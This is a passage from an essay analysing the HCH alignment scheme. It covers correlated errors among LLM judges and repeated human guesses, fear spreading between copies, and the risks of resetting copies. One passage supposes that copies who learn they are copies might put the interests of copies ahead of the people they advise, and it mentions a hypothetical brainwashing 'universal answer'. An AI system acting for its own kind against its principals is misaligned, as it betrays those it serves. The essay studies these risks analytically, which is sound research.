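variance of the average of n copies = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding copies shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but does nothing to ρ. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally good:

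n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to language models that judged which of two responses was better. Their main panel of ten judges used five small models with two kinds of prompt each. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21 on average, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number of judges measures lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models contained about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the judges could raise that number to three.

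These panels at least contained different models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, put the same question to one model several times, with some randomness in its replies, and counted the replies as votes. This setup is closer to a tree of Hughs. On one set of questions, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

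For people, the best evidence comes from a contest in which a Dutch casino chain offered €100,000 for guessing how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses over three years, many of them from people who guessed more than once. Averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people. In their model, the variance from each person's lasting bias was about twice the variance from random noise, which makes ρ about two thirds.

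Here is what the formula gives for ten answers from each source:

| Source of the ten answers | ρ | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of five small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| One person, guessing weeks apart | about 0.5 | 1.8 |
| One MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.4 |
| One person, guessing at one sitting | just over 0.8 | 1.2 |
| One Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | just over 1 |

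A million copies wouldn't do much better than ten, because n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. Exact copies could do worse than anything in the table, because if the simulation contains no randomness, copies that start from the same state and read the same words will write the same answer, and ρ will be 1.

Repeating a judgment sometimes improves accuracy. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment in which people ranked weights that all looked the same, so they couldn't remember their rankings from earlier sessions. One person's repeated errors were as independent as different people's errors. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* found that combining several decisions by one observer improved accuracy in matching unfamiliar faces. The errors of Hugh's copies may be less independent, even though the copies can't remember each other's answers. People presumably had no settled opinions about the weights, but Hugh may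 have had opinions about whether life matters for thirty years, and every copy shares them.

Training Hugh could make his answers even more alike. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, they were much more accurate, but so consistent that averaging one person's answers no longer helped. For counting asterisks, the added accuracy is worth that loss. But training Hugh would be a bad idea if it made him consistent without making him more accurate, and nobody can give him that kind of feedback on philosophical questions.

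### Fear that travels in messages

Resetting a copy erases its memory but not the messages it has already sent. People pass moods to one another. *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (2025) cites a 2002 study in which members of a group caught each other's moods, and a later experiment that found a similar effect through online posts.

Language models can produce the same pattern. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds in which a language model decided how each agent felt and behaved after perceiving its neighbours. Alarm spread outwards from the first frightened agents, although no rule copied emotions between agents, and on average part of the crowd stayed alarmed. The mix of personalities determined whether an ambiguous alarm started a panic, and a calm minority only dampened it. All copies of Hugh have the same personality,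 so if he is easily alarmed, there will be no calm minority to dampen the panic.

Those agents could see faces and hear screams, and they reconsidered how they felt every few seconds. Copies of Hugh exchange only text, which may carry less emotion. *MoltNet* (2026) compared posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with human posts on Reddit, and found that strong negative emotion was less prominent in the agents' posts.

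How far fear would spread in a tree depends on how often a message frightens its reader. Suppose a frightened copy sends out ten anxious sub-questions, each with a 5% chance of frightening the copy that receives it. Each frightened copy then frightens half a copy on average, so ten frightened copies become about 20, including the original ten. If the chance is above 10%, each frightened copy frightens more than one other on average, and the number of frightened copies tends to grow at each level down to the bottom of the tree.

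The best reply is that a designer can restrict the messages, perhaps to only an estimate and the evidence for it. That would remove much of the tone and block the fear, but it wouldn't stop copy C from reporting the mistaken 20%. It would also remove context that another copy might need, which was Wei Dai's objection to small pieces.

The commenter cousin_it suggested that HCH could contain a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. The definition only requires each copy to write what Hugh would write after seeing the other copies' answers. That might allow a tree in which everyone is calm, or one in which everyone despairs because every answer they receive is despairing. paulfchristiano accepted that there can be several solutions when chains of questions never end, and that designers would need to work to rule out a bad one. Vaniver's rule should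 help, since under it every question eventually reaches a copy who can answer it alone. The question itself could still upset that copy, but the copy wouldn't be repeating someone else's despair.

### The morning that every copy starts from

The reset argument works only if Hugh was healthy and calm when his state was saved. If a living Hugh has one bad day in ten, a designer can compare his answers across days and notice the odd ones. But if the designer saves him on a bad day, every copy starts in that state. An unusually good morning could also cause trouble, since reading a happy story lowered people's estimates of risk in Johnson and Tversky's study.

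To reduce this risk, the designer could save Hugh on several mornings and divide the work among the saved versions. In the casino data, two guesses by the same person correlated at more than 0.8 when made at the same time, but at about 0.5 when made weeks apart. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when they were made at the same time and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. (Players chose when to guess, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.) If Hugh is similar, five copies from one morning are worth about 1.2 independent judges, and five from mornings weeks apart about 1.7.

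Copies of Hugh saved on different days differ in mood but share the same history. If his father died slowly in pain when Hugh was twelve, every copy remembers it and may give more weight to suffering than other people would. That may be wise, but either way, comparing the copies won't reveal the tendency, because they all share it.

Each copy also meets a frightening thought for the first time, so none gets used to it as patients in exposure treatment do. If Hugh would get used to such thoughts without resets, r might be negative. Suppose that 100 of the questions involve the death of everyone Hugh loves, and that a fresh copy has a 5% chance of going wrong on each. A hundred fresh copies would spoil five answers on average, while a single Hugh whose chance halved after every such question would spoil about 0.1, so resetting him would make the results worse. Hugh might become less afraid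 over time, as the Innsbruck volunteers became less afraid of dying after seven weeks of exercises, or his distress might accumulate, as some clinicians describe.

A good answer to this objection is to let Hugh get used to the thoughts before saving his state. When Christiano considers how hard it would be to corrupt a person through text messages, he pictures a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom others have briefed on every issue they can think of. The briefing can't cover thoughts that nobody predicted, but it only has to happen once, and the designer can see how Hugh took it before copying him. If dwelling on such thoughts causes distress rather than reducing it, the preparation might harm him, but the designer would then see the distress in one man instead of in 10,000 copies.

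### Thoughts that take longer than an episode

Short episodes may protect Hugh and still produce bad answers if he needs longer to see the point. Suppose that after t days, his chance of having missed something essential is 0.2/t, and the chance that distress has spoiled his answer is 0.01 × t. (Both formulas are invented.)

| Length of episode | Missed the point | Spoiled by distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
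| 1 day | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 4 days | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 20 days | 1% | 20% | 21% |

A designer who looked only at distress would choose the shortest episode and get a great many shallow answers.

Even a simple guess can improve on a second try. Casino players who guessed more than once had a squared error 4% to 12% lower on their second guess than on their first, depending on the year, though the casino revealed nothing about the contents in between. Some may have talked to friends or found a better way of estimating, neither of which is possible for a copy of Hugh who answers once and then ends.

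Notes can preserve some of what a copy learned, if he can put it into words. Another option is to keep a copy who has had a good idea and is still calm, and start later copies from him. That would save the insight, including the parts he can't explain. But someone has to decide which copies did well, and they would have mistaken Carla for a great success on the night she discovered her theory of history.

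### Reasons to think one is a copy

Christiano credits Vladimir Slepnev with the point that idealized people might conclude they are in a simulation. This conclusion is easy to reach in a tree of copies. If Hugh knew the plan, he remembers sitting down to have his state saved. One living man and 10,000 copies all have that memory, so anyone who has it should put the chance of being a copy at 10,000 in 10,001, even if nothing feels unreal.

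A copy who works this out will also realize that he will cease to exist this afternoon. The reset meant to protect him gives him a reason to think about his own death, even if his question was about birth rates. He might also start caring about what happens to copies like himself at the expense of the people he is advising, a possibility Christiano attributes to Wei Dai.

The designer's best reply is to tell Hugh everything in advance and copy him only if he is content with it. Hugh could decide beforehand that his answers will matter just as much if he turns out to be a copy. They would probably matter more, since an AI would use the copies' answers. This should prevent the surprise, but Hugh might not stay content once he found that he was a copy, and no trial with a living person can settle whether he would.

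### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it could reduce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening Hugh | The chance h, if he is prone to distress | Reactions too rare to appear in testing |
| Preparing him before saving his state | Shock at familiar arguments, or at being a copy | Thoughts nobody predicted |
| Limiting messages | The spread of fear between copies | Wrong numbers in calm language |
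| Letting a copy decline | Answers from copies who know they are upset | Copies who feel fine |
| Testing under different moods | Undetected effects of mood on answers | Mistakes he makes in every mood |

Screening and preparation are attractive because the designer only has to do them for one person, but testing for a small h takes many trials. If Hugh answers 3,000 trial questions without a spoiled answer, the designer can be about 95% confident that h is below 0.001 for questions of that kind. To expect fewer than one spoiled answer in 10,000, the designer needs h below 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 clean trials, or nearly four years of full-time work at 15 minutes per trial. Copies of Hugh could finish much faster, but the designer would have to make them before knowing whether copying him was safe.

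Christiano was fairly optimistic about testing on this scale. He calculated that ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year. He would feel pretty safe assuming that none of 100 million random questions would turn a careful person against the project, but pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He had in mind people who stop cooperating, which is easier to recognize than an estimate that fear has made a little too high.

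Allowing copies to decline is easy, and it would be cruel not to. But because the copies are so similar, a question that makes one decline will probably make most of them decline, and then the tree has no answer. If a few do answer, they may be the ones who weren't bothered by something that ought to bother people. It would be better to pass the question to a different person. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, though, compared with 93.3% for three of the leading models alone, so a different judge is only useful if he is also reasonably good. Different people can also share a bias. In the casino's 2015 competition, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high.

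Only the mood test checks Hugh's answers, and the copies it compares would differ only in mood. The designer could save Hugh when he was calm, tired, sad and frightened, give all four copies the same question, and compare the log-odds of their estimates. If the frightened Hugh's odds are consistently twice the calm Hugh's, the designer knows how much fear shifts his estimates. Preparation might prevent more harm, but without something like this test nobody would know whether it had worked. The test makes some copies miserable on purpose, which is a serious objection if they can feel it.

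The designer shouldn't simply average the four answers. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* describes experiments in which people made a second estimate from the point of view of someone who disagreed with them. The second estimate could make the average worse when the true answer was near one end of the scale, such as the share of American adults who own a cell phone (95%). The risk of extinction may be near the other end. If the calm Hugh correctly says 2% and the frightened Hugh says 20%, the average is 11%.

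Nobody seems to have measured the numbers that determine how much a reset helps. For questions about death, meaning or extinction, these include the chance h, the size and sign of r, the chance that an anxious message upsets its reader, and the rate at which upset people would decline if they could. Researchers could estimate most of these for language models in a few weeks by giving fresh copies thousands of such questions and comparing their answers with those of copies that had already answered hundreds. The correlation between errors is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answers, which become available within months for forecasting questions but never for questions like "Does anything matter?"
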